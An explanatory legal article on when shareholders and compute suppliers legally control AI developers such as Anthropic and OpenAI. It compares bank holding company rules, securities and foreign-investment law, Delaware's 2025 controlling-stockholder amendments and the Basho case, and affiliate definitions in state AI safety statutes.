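# Legal tests for control of AI developers by investors and compute suppliers

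## What control means, and why bank law is the comparison

In law, control is power over another company's management or policies. A company that owns most of another's shares nearly always has control. Under many laws, a much smaller holding can also give control. Because the threshold varies by law, an investor can control a company under one statute but not under another.

The question has become practical for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These developers need enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run their models. They buy it from a few large companies, several of which also own shares in them. Suppose a company owns part of a developer or supplies its compute, or did so until last year. When does it legally control the developer?

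The answer matters for decisions about whether to train, test, release, restrict or withdraw a model because of its risks. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. How far a chief executive can keep such a promise depends partly on who can overrule or replace him.

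Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all fund and supply the leading AI developers. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and build rival ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also held about 27 percent of OpenAI, another large Azure customer, in October 2025. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság reports both the agreement and the stake in *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments by Amazon and Nvidia, a partnership with Amazon and new computing capacity from Nvidia. When Anthropic listed, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and the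 chip companies AMD, Broadcom and TSMC bought shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

This overlap is unusual outside the AI industry. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, studied 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. Deals in which the investor also traded with the company it funded made up 46.4 percent of the value of investments between AI companies, and in 64 percent of these relationships the investor was a seller investing in its own customer, according to Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé*. In a broad sample of American companies, only 3.3 percent of customer-supplier relationships came with a shareholding. The 46.4 percent figure is probably somewhat high, because the economists counted the whole of a funding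 round whenever one participant traded with the target. They also gave an innocent reason for the pattern, which is that a supplier can see how fast its customer uses up chips or capacity and so can judge the customer's prospects better than an outside lender can.

### Four routes to influence

An outside company can influence a developer through votes, board seats, contract rights, or the developer's dependence on what it supplies.

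Voting securities are shares or similar interests that carry a right to vote, above all for directors, who appoint and dismiss the managers. Nonvoting shares give their holder a portion of the profits and of any rise in value, but not that vote. Suppose one sister owns 40 percent of a family bakery's voting shares and thirty cousins own the rest. If few of the cousins come to meetings, she will usually get her way without a majority. If her shares were nonvoting, she would collect the same dividends but could influence decisions only by persuading her cousins.

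Anthropic separates economic rights from voting power. Amazon and Google own Class N shares, which carry economic rights but generally no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reported from the company's filing. The seven co-founders hold a single share through Founder LLC that carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share, which elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders or the trust, The Tech Portal reported.

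A large nonvoting shareholder still has some influence, for reasons the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave in its 2008 *Policy statement on equity investments in banks and bank holding companies*. Such an investor has a lot of money at stake and is among the first to lose it, so it has a strong motive to press its views. Managers have a motive to listen because they may need to raise more capital from it, and because an unhappy shareholder would alarm the market by selling a large block. The Federal Reserve therefore looks at total equity, an investor's share of all ownership capital, voting and nonvoting together. In 2008 it also counted nonvoting shares as voting shares from the start if their holder could choose to convert them.

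Board seats give an investor a voice before a question reaches the shareholders. If an investor in a small hotel chain can name two of its five directors, those two need to win over only one colleague to choose a new general manager. A board observer attends meetings, receives the information and can offer advice, but cannot vote. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2008 that such observers had not given an investor control in the cases it had considered.

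A contract can give a company power over a business in which it owns no shares. A café franchisee, for example, may own all of her business and still need the franchisor's consent to change the menu, the opening hours or the coffee. The franchisor has the final say on these points even though it has no vote at her meetings.

Dependence on supply is harder to see, since nobody has to write it down. If a baker gets all his flour from one mill and no other mill delivers to his town, he will hesitate to do anything the miller dislikes, even though the miller has no share, seat or written right of veto. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that relying on a few partners and suppliers could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute. How much a particular supplier could do depends on the terms of its contract and on how quickly the developer could move its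 work elsewhere.

Influence by any of these routes can fall well short of control. In 2008 the Federal Reserve distinguished the two by where the decision is made. A minority investor in a bank may discuss any policy with the managers, and may argue for a different dividend, leaving a line of business, a merger or even new managers. This counts only as having a say, provided that the bank's own shareholders, directors or managers remain free to refuse. The investor must not have a contractual right to determine or veto the bank's major policies. By analogy, an investor that urges a developer to hold back a model has a say in a safety decision, but it has more than a say if the developer cannot release the model without its signature.

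### The Bank Holding Company Act

American bank regulators have worked on this distinction for decades and have produced the most detailed account of it. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 applies to any company that controls a bank. It does not govern AI developers as such, so applying its test to OpenAI or Anthropic only illustrates how a similar test would treat the facts. The comparison is useful because the facts are of the same kind. Under *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), the rule that now sets out its approach, the Federal Reserve judges influence by weighing an investor's voting shares and total equity, the presence of other large shareholders, board seats, contract terms that restrict management, and business dealings between the two companies. These factors cover all four routes.

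The Act grew out of a dispute over Transamerica, a conglomerate that had bought up banks in many places. The Federal Reserve had failed to stop it with ordinary antitrust law. Transamerica also owned insurance businesses, oil and gas operations, fish canneries, and makers of frozen food and kitchen tools. *Banking and Antitrust*, a 2024 essay by Omarova, a law professor, and Steele, a former Treasury official, describes how such companies used the holding-company form to get around limits on where a bank could open branches. Members of Congress feared that a few of these groups would gather up the country's deposits, and that insiders would use the banks' money to enrich themselves or finance risky ventures.

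The Federal Reserve has interpreted the Act with two purposes in mind. The first is to make sure that whoever controls a bank has the money and managerial ability to run it safely. The second is to keep banking separate from commerce, so that a company with its own business to promote does not also direct a bank. The 2008 statement adds to the first purpose the argument that, in fairness, an owner that takes the profits of running a bank should also stand ready to support it when it is in trouble. An investor that wants to limit its losses to what it put in must therefore limit its influence too. That reasoning carries over to AI developers fairly easily, at least as an argument. The case for separating banking from commerce carries over much less well because it rests on facts about banks, above all their privileged position in creating money and credit.

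The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 defined a bank holding company as one that held 25 percent or more of the voting shares of each of two or more banks, or that controlled the election of a majority of the directors of each of two or more banks. In 1968 the staff of a House subcommittee, studying banks' own holdings in other companies, concluded that control was a matter of qualitative judgment, citing shared directors, large blocks of stock, substantial loans and even informal social ties. The 1956 tests were easy to apply, but an investor could arrange its stake to fall below both and still direct a bank's management or policies. Congress therefore amended the Act in 1970 to let the Federal Reserve Board find control from the facts.

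Some people suspect investors in AI developers of the same tactic. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) wrote that the technology companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic stop short of control "only because that would actually raise red flags". He offered no evidence about motives, and a company may have other reasons to want a minority stake. But the incentive he describes exists in banking, where a commercial company that controls a bank may have to sell its other businesses.

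The three-part definition that resulted is still in force. Under the text in the Federal Reserve's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956*, a company has control over a bank or any other company if:

- it owns, controls or has power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of the other company's voting securities, directly or through others;
- it controls in any manner the election of a majority of the other company's directors or trustees; or
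- the Board determines, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it directly or indirectly exercises a controlling influence over the other company's management or policies.

The 25 percent test applies to any class of voting shares, so an investor with a quarter of one small class meets it even if that class carries few of the company's votes. When the Board decides whether there is a controlling influence, Congress requires it to presume that a company with less than 5 percent of any class of voting securities does not have control. In other proceedings under the Act, a company cannot be held to have had control at a time when it was below 5 percent, unless the Board had already found a controlling influence.

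To take Anthropic as an illustration, two holders could control it at once under this definition, a slightly odd result that the Act allows. Founder LLC, with 50.1 percent of the vote, would meet the 25 percent test. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would meet the test about electing directors if it counts as a "company", a term that excludes trusts that must end within about 25 years. Amazon and Google, whose shares generally carry no votes, would meet neither fixed test, and if they held no voting securities, they would be presumed not to control Anthropic. They would count as controlling it only if they were found to have a controlling influence.

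### How little influence is enough

The Federal Reserve Board does not require an investor to dominate a company to have a controlling influence over it. It has found that a controlling influence is possible even when the investor could not determine the outcome of a significant matter. The Board relied on its 1977 decision about a company named Patagonia, which drew on a 1941 court ruling under a utilities law with nearly the same wording. That court held that a company can have a controlling influence without always getting its way. In 2008 the Board said the test requires more than a "modicum of influence" and is met by influence that is "significant but less than absolute control". Its best argument came from the 25 percent test. Congress treated a quarter of the votes as control without further inquiry, even though that share rarely lets anyone dictate decisions, so it would be strange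 if the more flexible test required domination.

The Board also wrote in 2020, quoting a federal appeals court, that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". The case supports a narrower point. Investors, mostly from Mexico, wanted a bank in Conroe, Texas, and their lawyer had told them that the Board would not approve foreign control. Their Cayman Islands company, Interamericas, secretly secured the loans that local residents used to buy the shares, and the lawyer voted those shares under a ten-year trust agreement. Interamericas later took nonvoting shares in the bank's holding company. When the Board imposed penalties, the company and its associate Peter Ulrich replied that the crucial voting shares had been in escrow since 1988, where neither side had access to them.

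Barksdale (1997), writing for the court in *Interamericas Investments, Ltd. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, rejected this because Ulrich could waive the escrow condition on his own and demand the shares. The judge used the phrase about potential manipulation while discussing the power to vote 25 percent of a bank's shares, and he expressly declined to decide whether the defendants had also exercised a controlling influence. The case is therefore good authority that the power to vote 25 percent of the shares counts as control even if unused, but it gives little support for any view of how much influence is enough below that level.

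Lawyers for investors think the Board finds control too easily. Commenting on the draft 2020 rule, the law firm Davis Polk (2019) argued that Congress had meant "actual control", and that the Federal Reserve first read the Act this way but drifted from that reading in 1984, perhaps unintentionally. Other commenters warned that low thresholds would discourage banks from investing in technology start-ups. The Board answered that its practice fits the statute, its history and the case law. The Act's wording partly supports both sides. Its definition of control refers to a company that "exercises" a controlling influence, which sounds like conduct, while its definition of a subsidiary refers to the "power" to exercise one. The Board's procedural rule, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Control proceedings*, follows the second wording.

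Omarova and Steele make the opposite objection, that the Federal Reserve narrowed its own authority with the 2020 rule at a time when large technology companies want the benefits of owning banks without the duties. The rule still lets the Board find a controlling influence on the facts of any case, but the Federal Reserve said it does not generally expect to do so unless an investor triggers one of the rule's presumptions of control. These presumptions treat certain combinations of shareholdings, board seats, contract rights and business dealings as control unless the company proves otherwise.

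## Choosing the legal test and knowing what a finding triggers

Whether Microsoft controls OpenAI depends on which law applies. If Microsoft's shares carry ordinary votes, its stake of about 27 percent is above the 25 percent threshold in US bank law but below the one-third threshold that Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, adopted in 2025. US securities law has no fixed threshold, and merger law in Britain and the EU uses its own tests.

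The differences between the tests make more sense in light of what a finding of control triggers. The Federal Reserve, for example, uses two tests. An investor that acquires 10 percent of a bank's voting shares usually has to file a one-time notice under the Change in Bank Control Act. A company that has control under the Bank Holding Company Act becomes subject to ongoing regulation, including examinations, capital requirements and limits on its other businesses. Some commenters on the 2020 rule wanted one definition for both laws, but the Federal Reserve declined, saying that the laws address different concerns. Anyone asking whether an investor controls an AI developer therefore has to decide first what the answer will be used for.

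### Securities law and foreign investment

In securities law, which protects people who buy and sell shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines control as the direct or indirect "power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company. The power may come from voting shares, a contract or anything else. J. Travis Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, pointed out in *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC* (2018) that this definition does not require any shareholding.

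Practising lawyers have filled the gap with a rule of thumb: they presume that a holder of 10 percent of a widely held company can control it, provided that the holder and the managers are on the same side. Laster describes the rule in a later Delaware opinion, *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco* (2026). He also cites a 1940 ruling in which the SEC found that an 18 percent shareholder had control because he had managed the company and set its policies for years.

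A controlling person can be liable alongside the company when the company misleads investors, unless it can show good faith or a similar defence. It also faces limits on reselling the company's shares to the public. If a court found that a cloud supplier controlled Anthropic in this sense, the supplier could be liable for misleading statements Anthropic made to its shareholders, including statements about safety, but it would not become responsible for Anthropic's safety decisions.

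The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Its regulation, 31 CFR 800.208, defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone uses that power. The power can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together. The regulation sets no percentage threshold either. Its examples of important matters include selling major assets, closing or relocating research facilities, choosing new lines of business, appointing senior managers and setting policy on confidential technical information. It also lists ordinary minority shareholder protections that do not amount to control on their own, such as a veto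 over the sale of substantially all the company's assets.

The release of an AI model is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and a foreign investor with a veto over releases would struggle to argue that they were unimportant. If CFIUS finds control, it can examine the deal and impose conditions on it, and the President can block the deal or order the investor to sell. CFIUS can also review some foreign investments without control, if the business works with critical technology and the investor gets a board seat, a board observer or access to technical secrets. These rules don't apply to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, which are American, but they matter for the foreign funds that invest alongside them.

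### Delaware before 2025

Delaware law applies to OpenAI and Anthropic because both are Delaware corporations. Its control test determines whether a shareholder owes fiduciary duties. An ordinary shareholder may vote purely in its own interest, but a controlling shareholder must not use its position to enrich itself at the expense of the company and the other shareholders. If a controller makes a deal with the company and someone sues, the court may apply the "entire fairness" standard, which requires the controller to prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair.

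Until 2025 the courts found control if a shareholder had a majority of the votes, or had less but in fact controlled the company's business. Actual control could be general or limited to the transaction in dispute. Pollman and Will (2025), in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control*, treat the transaction-specific form as a creation of recent decades, while Laster, who sits on the same court as Will, traces it back to a 1938 decision.

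An investor's percentage stake was a poor guide to control under the old law. In *Guilbeau*, Laster recalled that the court had found a 35 percent shareholder in control in one case and a 46 percent shareholder not in control in another. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Parses 'Control' as Musk, SB 21 Appeals Loom* (2025) reported a ruling that an investor with 41 percent lacked control over a transaction. Writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), Laster attributed some of the inconsistency to two schools of judges. Judges in the functional school counted many sources of influence and accepted that, combined with these, a fairly small block of votes could be enough. Judges in the formal school looked at control over the board, gave little weight to anything except share ownership, and treated one third of the votes as a practical minimum.

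### How Georgetown came to control Basho

*Basho* is the functional school's fullest account of control by contract. Basho Technologies was a database software start-up that spent more than it earned. Georgetown, an investment vehicle run by Chester Davenport, invested about $2 million in February 2011, and Davenport joined the board. In June 2012 Georgetown invested another $5 million and gained a second board seat. The preferred shares from that round gave the holders of a majority of the series a veto over issuing any shares of equal or higher rank, and Georgetown held that majority. Davenport told his colleagues that Georgetown was now "the sole life line of the Company for money".

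Davenport, of the investor Georgetown, wanted total control of Basho before selling it soon afterwards. In the autumn of 2012 Basho's chief executive brought in a signed $10 million term sheet from Updata, a venture capital firm. The deal would have removed some of Georgetown's blocking rights, so Georgetown refused consent and instead offered a loan of up to $7.5 million in monthly instalments of $1.5 million. Tokyo Electron, a customer that wanted to invest $3.75 million, could do so only after Basho had agreed to borrow. The chief executive resigned. Georgetown paid the first instalment on time and the later ones weeks late, which Davenport described as a way "to force Management to cooperate". He also had Basho's investment bank, Cowen, clear matters with Georgetown before discussing them with Basho's managers.

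In November 2013 Georgetown proposed a new Series G round. It would contribute about $10 million, of which only $2.6 million was new money and the rest was the loan converted into shares. In return it would get first claim on three times its investment, shares convertible into stock with ten votes each, and five of the seven board seats. Basho had 72 hours to answer. A board committee rejected the offer, then changed its mind after Davenport threatened to cut off the loan.

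Another investor, Southeast Venture Partners, then offered terms that Davenport admitted at trial were better. He told his team to "play along with them until time runs out". For two months he alternated between support and hostility, and he threatened to sue the new chief executive and the chairman personally. Southeast also had no committed fund, and its backers decided deal by deal. Its key backer, who had doubts about both the terms and Davenport, dropped out in January 2014. By then the chairman doubted that Basho could meet its next payroll. The same night, Georgetown sent a revised Series G proposal and gave the board less than 20 hours to respond. The board accepted, and Georgetown gained a majority of both the votes and the board.

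Georgetown did not have a majority before that deal, so the plaintiffs had to prove that it had controlled this one decision. Laster held that the potential to control the company was not enough for this purpose. Bank law is less strict, since the power to vote 25 percent counts as control even if nobody uses it. He found actual control in the combination of Georgetown's actions. It had used its contract rights to block other financing, spread misinformation about its intentions, undermined the managers, steered Cowen and threatened the directors.

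Laster wrote that the veto alone would not have been sufficient to establish control. He added that a veto over new shares might matter little at a company that was profitable or could borrow elsewhere. Basho was unprofitable and could not. Georgetown and Davenport could not show that the Series G financing was fair, and Laster ordered them to pay $17.5 million plus interest. He awarded another $2.8 million for what they and a Georgetown employee did afterwards, when Georgetown ran the company through a small executive committee and turned away more outside capital. Basho had stopped operating by 2017, and its shares were worthless. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

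Laster's examples of influence that can contribute to control include being a company's key customer or supplier, so in principle the reasoning could extend to a shareholder that also sells a developer its compute. A developer with no other source of compute is in much the same position as Basho was with no other source of cash. Few plaintiffs will have evidence as good as the plaintiffs had in Basho, though, because Davenport repeatedly put his plans in emails.

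### Whether the 2025 definition would still catch it

Delaware's legislature replaced the old approach in March 2025, in a bill known as SB 21. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a controlling stockholder is now someone who:

- has a majority of the votes for directors, or for directors who hold a majority of the board's votes;
- has a right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board; or
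- has power "functionally equivalent" to a majority holder's, through at least one third of the votes together with managerial authority over the company.

At Anthropic, the co-founders' company meets the first of these, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appears to meet the second. Amazon and Google, as largely nonvoting shareholders, meet none of these, regardless of how much compute Anthropic buys from them.

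Georgetown would probably not meet the definition of a controller for the Series G deal itself. Before the deal, it had less than half the votes and had named two of about eight directors. Even if it held a third of the votes, the plaintiffs would have had to prove general managerial authority, because the definition does not cover control over a single transaction. In 2018 they did not try to show control that broad. After Series G closed, Georgetown had a majority and would plainly qualify. The new law would therefore still treat it as a controller for the conduct behind the $2.8 million award, but probably not for the conduct behind the $17.5 million.

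Even then, the other shareholders would have a claim. Davenport owed duties as a director whatever Georgetown's status was, and he probably could not rely on his colleagues' approval because he had misled them. Section 144 also preserves claims against anyone who knowingly helps a director breach those duties, and Georgetown would be an obvious defendant. However, the plaintiffs would have to prove more, and they could no longer make Georgetown prove that the deal was fair.

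The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that the old category survives because the definition applies only "for purposes of this section", so courts may still find controllers of the older kind outside it. Mirvis (2025), in *SB 21's § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, answers that another clause forbids courts from deeming anyone who does not meet the definition a controlling stockholder. He adds that the professors' reading would treat a shareholder with 30 percent more harshly than one with 40 percent, since only the larger holder could use the new protections. His reading seems better, though the professors have a point about the wording, because the clause he relies on uses the term that the section defines for its own purposes.

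Laster has since taken Mirvis's side, at least in passing, writing in *Guilbeau* that the amendment creates "a hard one-third floor" for control. The remark did not decide the case, which was already pending when the new law came in, and Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int’l Holdco, Inc* (2026) treats it as a strong hint about an open debate. The investor in that case, Cleveland Avenue, had 26.4 percent of the votes in a company that was running out of money and took part in a harsh rescue financing. Laster found no control even under the old test, because there were other large shareholders, an agreement fixed the board's make-up, and Cleveland had named only one of the ten directors.

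He did explain why a block of that size matters. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the holders of 80 turn up to vote, so that 41 votes win. Cleveland starts with 26.4 votes and needs only 14.6 of the other 53.6, about 27 percent, while its opponents need roughly three quarters. That arithmetic helps explain why so many American statutes presume control at 10, 20 or 25 percent, and it makes Delaware's one-third threshold look high.

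The new law also made it easier for controllers to protect their deals with the company. Such a deal is now safe from damages and injunctions for breach of fiduciary duty if it is approved by either an informed committee of disinterested directors with power to reject it or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. A buyout of all the other shareholders needs both approvals for this protection. A controller without the necessary approval can still defend the deal as fair.

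The Delaware Supreme Court upheld these protections in February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court rejected arguments that the law took away the Court of Chancery's traditional powers and that it wiped out existing claims. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) notes that the ruling shields controllers, directors and officers if they follow the steps. The ruling did not settle the argument about older kinds of controller.

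Lower-court decisions since then have begun to show how much protection amended Section 144 gives. *Ayers v. Foley*, decided in June 2026, held that shared board service, business relationships and joint investments in sports teams were not enough to rebut the presumption that a director is disinterested, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*. An AI developer's directors may well have similar ties to its suppliers. In August, in *Dodiya*, the court refused at an early stage to protect a deal, though it dismissed most of the directors from the case. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) calls the facts of that deal egregious.

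### Affiliates in the state AI safety laws

AI safety law already uses control to define a developer's affiliates. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

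This makes no difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own revenue is far above the threshold, but it could matter a great deal to a young laboratory with rich backers and few customers. For example, a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue might hold 30 percent of the votes in a laboratory with $80 million in revenue. Without a finding of control, the laboratory is a small developer, which must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. If the cloud company controls it, the two companies' revenues count together, and the laboratory must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, send state officials summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. It can then face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

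All these duties would fall on the laboratory. The cloud company would not become a frontier developer unless it had trained a frontier model itself. Under bank law, by contrast, a finding of control brings the investor under regulation.

SB 53 does not define control, so the result in this example depends on where a court looks for a definition. The SEC's rules define an affiliate in almost the same words as SB 53, which is a good reason to borrow the SEC's definition of control and look at all the facts. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bank Holding Companies and Change in Bank Control (Regulation Y)* (2023) defines affiliates of banks in very similar words, and under its definition the cloud company would automatically have control, because its 30 percent is above the 25 percent threshold. Under Delaware's definition it would not, at least on votes alone, because 30 percent is less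 than a third. The SEC's definition seems the most natural choice for a statute about companies in general.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same $500 million threshold as California's law and largely follows its definitions. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. A California ruling on control would not bind courts in either state, so the same lab could in principle count as large in one state but not in another.

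### Regulator, merger review or lawsuit

If a company appears to have a controlling influence over a bank or another company, the Federal Reserve Board may issue a preliminary determination of control. The company then has 30 days, which the Board can extend, to respond in writing. It can submit a plan to end the control relationship, apply for approval to keep it, or contest the finding with supporting facts and, if it wishes, request a hearing. A company that does not respond loses the right to a hearing and to present more information. If the company requests a hearing and material facts are in dispute, the Board must order a hearing or other suitable proceeding, at which the presumptions of control apply. The Board then issues a final order.

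Suppose an AI regulator had the same procedure and wrote to a cloud company that held a veto over a developer's model releases. The cloud company could give up the veto, seek approval for it, or deny that it amounted to control. If it ended the relationship by also cutting off the developer's compute, it might do the developer more harm than the veto had.

A merger review usually examines a single deal. CFIUS, for example, has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation, after which the President has 15 days to decide. Such a review is quick and can stop a harmful deal before it closes, but it is poorly suited to influence that grows afterwards. A reviewer looking at Georgetown's investment in June 2012 would have seen a minority shareholder with two directors and a fairly ordinary veto, because the loan, the late payments and the threats all came later.

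In a shareholder lawsuit, a court can examine the full course of events. The trial in *Basho* had 866 joint exhibits, including emails in which Davenport explained himself, which a review of the contracts would not have turned up. But the former chairman did not sue until December 2015, almost two years after Series G, and by the time the appeal ended in October 2019, there was no company left to repair. The remedy was money for the investors. An outsider harmed by a rushed model release could not bring this kind of claim, and shareholders would have little reason to bring one over a release that endangered the public but profited them all.

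| Test | Threshold for control | What a finding triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Holding Company Act | 25 percent of any class of voting securities, control over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence on the facts | Permanent supervision of the investor, capital rules and limits on its other businesses |
| SEC definition | No percentage; power to direct management and policies by any means | Possible liability for the company's violations; limits on reselling shares |
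| CFIUS, 31 CFR 800.208 | No percentage; a foreign investor's power to decide important matters, even if unused | Review of the deal, with possible conditions, prohibition or forced sale |
| Delaware before 2025 | Majority of votes, or actual control, even of one transaction | Fiduciary duties; the controller may have to prove its deals with the company fair |
| Delaware since 2025 | Majority of votes, right to choose most directors, or one third of votes plus managerial authority | Fiduciary duties, with protection for deals that disinterested directors or shareholders approve |
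| California's SB 53 | Control, which the statute leaves undefined | The affiliate's revenue counts toward the developer's $500 million threshold |

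## Counting shares and board seats under the US bank rules

An examiner can apply much of the Federal Reserve's 2020 control rule by counting, starting with the investor's percentage of each class of voting securities. The statute presumes no control below 5 percent and makes control automatic at 25, and the rule adds thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 percent. The more votes an investor has, the less additional evidence the Board needs to presume control. The Federal Reserve reasoned that Congress, by choosing the two end points, had implied that an investor near 25 percent is more likely to have control than one near 5 percent, and said its own experience supported this.

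An investor can rebut a presumption of control, but a holding of 25 percent is conclusive. The rule covers investments in banks and by companies that own banks, so the OpenAI and Anthropic cases below are only illustrations.

### Which shares carry votes

A share counts as nonvoting only if it meets three conditions. First, any votes it carries must be limited to the protective matters that statutes customarily reserve for a class of shareholders, such as a change in the terms of their own shares or the issue of shares that rank ahead of them. Second, it must be an essentially passive investment. Third, it must give its holder no part in choosing directors. The share's label does not matter, so common stock can be nonvoting, and preferred stock that elects a director is voting stock.

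An investor controls a share if it owns the share or can vote or sell it. It also controls other people's shares if it has an agreement that restricts what they may do with them. If two investors each own 13 percent of a developer's votes and the first promises to vote as the second directs, the second controls 26 percent, which is over the statutory threshold. The rule has exceptions for common arrangements that give little real power, including rights of first refusal, pledges of shares as security for a genuine loan, and short-term revocable proxies.

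Once a company controls 5 percent of a class of a developer's voting shares, the examiner adds the shares controlled by the company's directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families. If a cloud company held 6 percent of a developer, and the cloud company's founder and largest shareholder personally owned another 5 percent, the cloud company would count as having 11 percent. The Board requires this because these people are well placed to vote as a bloc with the company. Their shares are not added if the company has less than 15 percent and they hold at least half of every voting class, because they then probably control the developer themselves.

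The examiner then calculates the percentage by number of shares and by number of votes, and uses the higher figure. If an investor owns 10 of the 100 shares in a class and each of its shares carries ten votes while the others carry one, it has 10 percent of the shares but about 53 percent of the votes, so the examiner uses 53 percent. Commenters asked the Board to count only votes, but it kept both measures because an investor could otherwise use shares with unequal voting power to stay under the limits.

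### Options and convertible shares

The Board counts options, warrants (rights to buy new shares from the company at a set price) and convertible instruments as if the investor had already exercised or converted them. An investor with 4 of a company's 100 voting shares and a warrant for 20 more counts as holding 24 out of 120, or 20 percent. The calculation generally ignores everyone else's warrants, which makes the investor's percentage as high as it could be. If the number of shares depends on a formula, the Board uses the largest number the formula could produce.

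Many commenters wanted a narrower approach. Some suggested counting an option only if its holder could exercise it within 60 days, or only if exercising it would be profitable at the current share price. The Board replied that the second idea could put an investor in control of a bank because the share price had changed, before the investor could apply for approval. It also saw no practical way to decide when a condition for exercise was too remote to matter.

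The bank rules make some exceptions when counting an investor's voting shares. An investor does not control shares it has agreed to buy until the purchase closes. It also does not control shares in future issues merely because it has a right to buy enough of them to keep its existing percentage. Preferred shares that gain a vote on directors after the company misses six quarterly dividends count as nonvoting until then.

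The exception that matters most for AI developers concerns shares that gain votes only when somebody else owns them. These stay out of the count if they can never become voting shares in the hands of the investor or its affiliates, and if they gain votes only after one of four kinds of transfer:

- a widespread public distribution;
- a transfer back to the company that issued them;
- transfers in which no buyer, or group of associated buyers, receives 2 percent or more of any voting class;
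- a transfer to a buyer that would have more than 50 percent of every voting class without these shares.

An investor subject to these limits can sell its whole stake, but it cannot use the sale to give one buyer of its choice a large new block of votes. The Board's general reason for treating convertible instruments as the shares they convert into also applies here, because the Board regards the power to transfer such an instrument as a form of control over those shares.

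### Total equity

The Board presumes that an investor with one third or more of a company's total equity controls it, even if the investor has no votes. In explaining this presumption, the Board repeated its 2008 reasoning about the motives of large investors and the managers who depend on them. The 2019 draft of the rule, like the 2008 policy, had a stricter limit of 25 percent for investors with at least 15 percent of the votes. The final rule applies the one-third limit to all investors. The Board accepted that nonvoting equity is a weaker means of control than votes and should not have the same 25 percent cap that Congress set for votes.

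The calculation uses the company's balance sheet. For each class of stock, the examiner multiplies the investor's percentage of the class by the shareholders' equity assigned to that class, then adds the results and divides by total shareholders' equity. The calculation assigns past profits and losses to the common stock, which can produce odd results in a start-up. Suppose common shareholders put in $50 million and preferred shareholders put in another $50 million, $20 million of it from one investor. After losses of $45 million, the common stock is worth $5 million on the books and total equity is $55 million. The investor then has 36 percent of the equity, although it supplied only a fifth of the money.

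Commenters pointed out this problem, but the Board kept the formula and did not exempt start-ups. An investor must calculate its share only when it acquires more equity, so the company's losses alone will not put the investor over the limit, although its next purchase might. The Board can also count debt as equity if it works like equity, for example because it ranks behind other debts or has a very long term. Similarly, it can leave out shares that work like debt. It expects to do either only rarely.

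The Board also presumes control if an investor's consolidated accounts include the other company under US accounting standards, because those standards generally require consolidation only where there is a controlling financial interest. The Board considered a similar presumption for investors using the equity method, which applies to substantial stakes short of control. It dropped the idea after commenters objected that this would in practice lower the threshold from 25 percent of the votes to 20.

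### Directors, committees and shared managers

After the money come the people. Each presumption below requires a minimum share of some voting class as well as the relationship described.

| Investor's share of a voting class | The Board presumes control if the investor also has |
|---|---|
| 5 percent or more | a quarter or more of the board; or directors who can make or block major operational or policy decisions; or more than one shared senior manager; or one of its employees or directors as the company's chief executive |
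| 10 percent or more | more than a quarter of the seats on a board committee that can bind the company; or a proxy campaign to elect a quarter or more of the board |
| 15 percent or more | a representative who chairs the board; or any shared senior manager |

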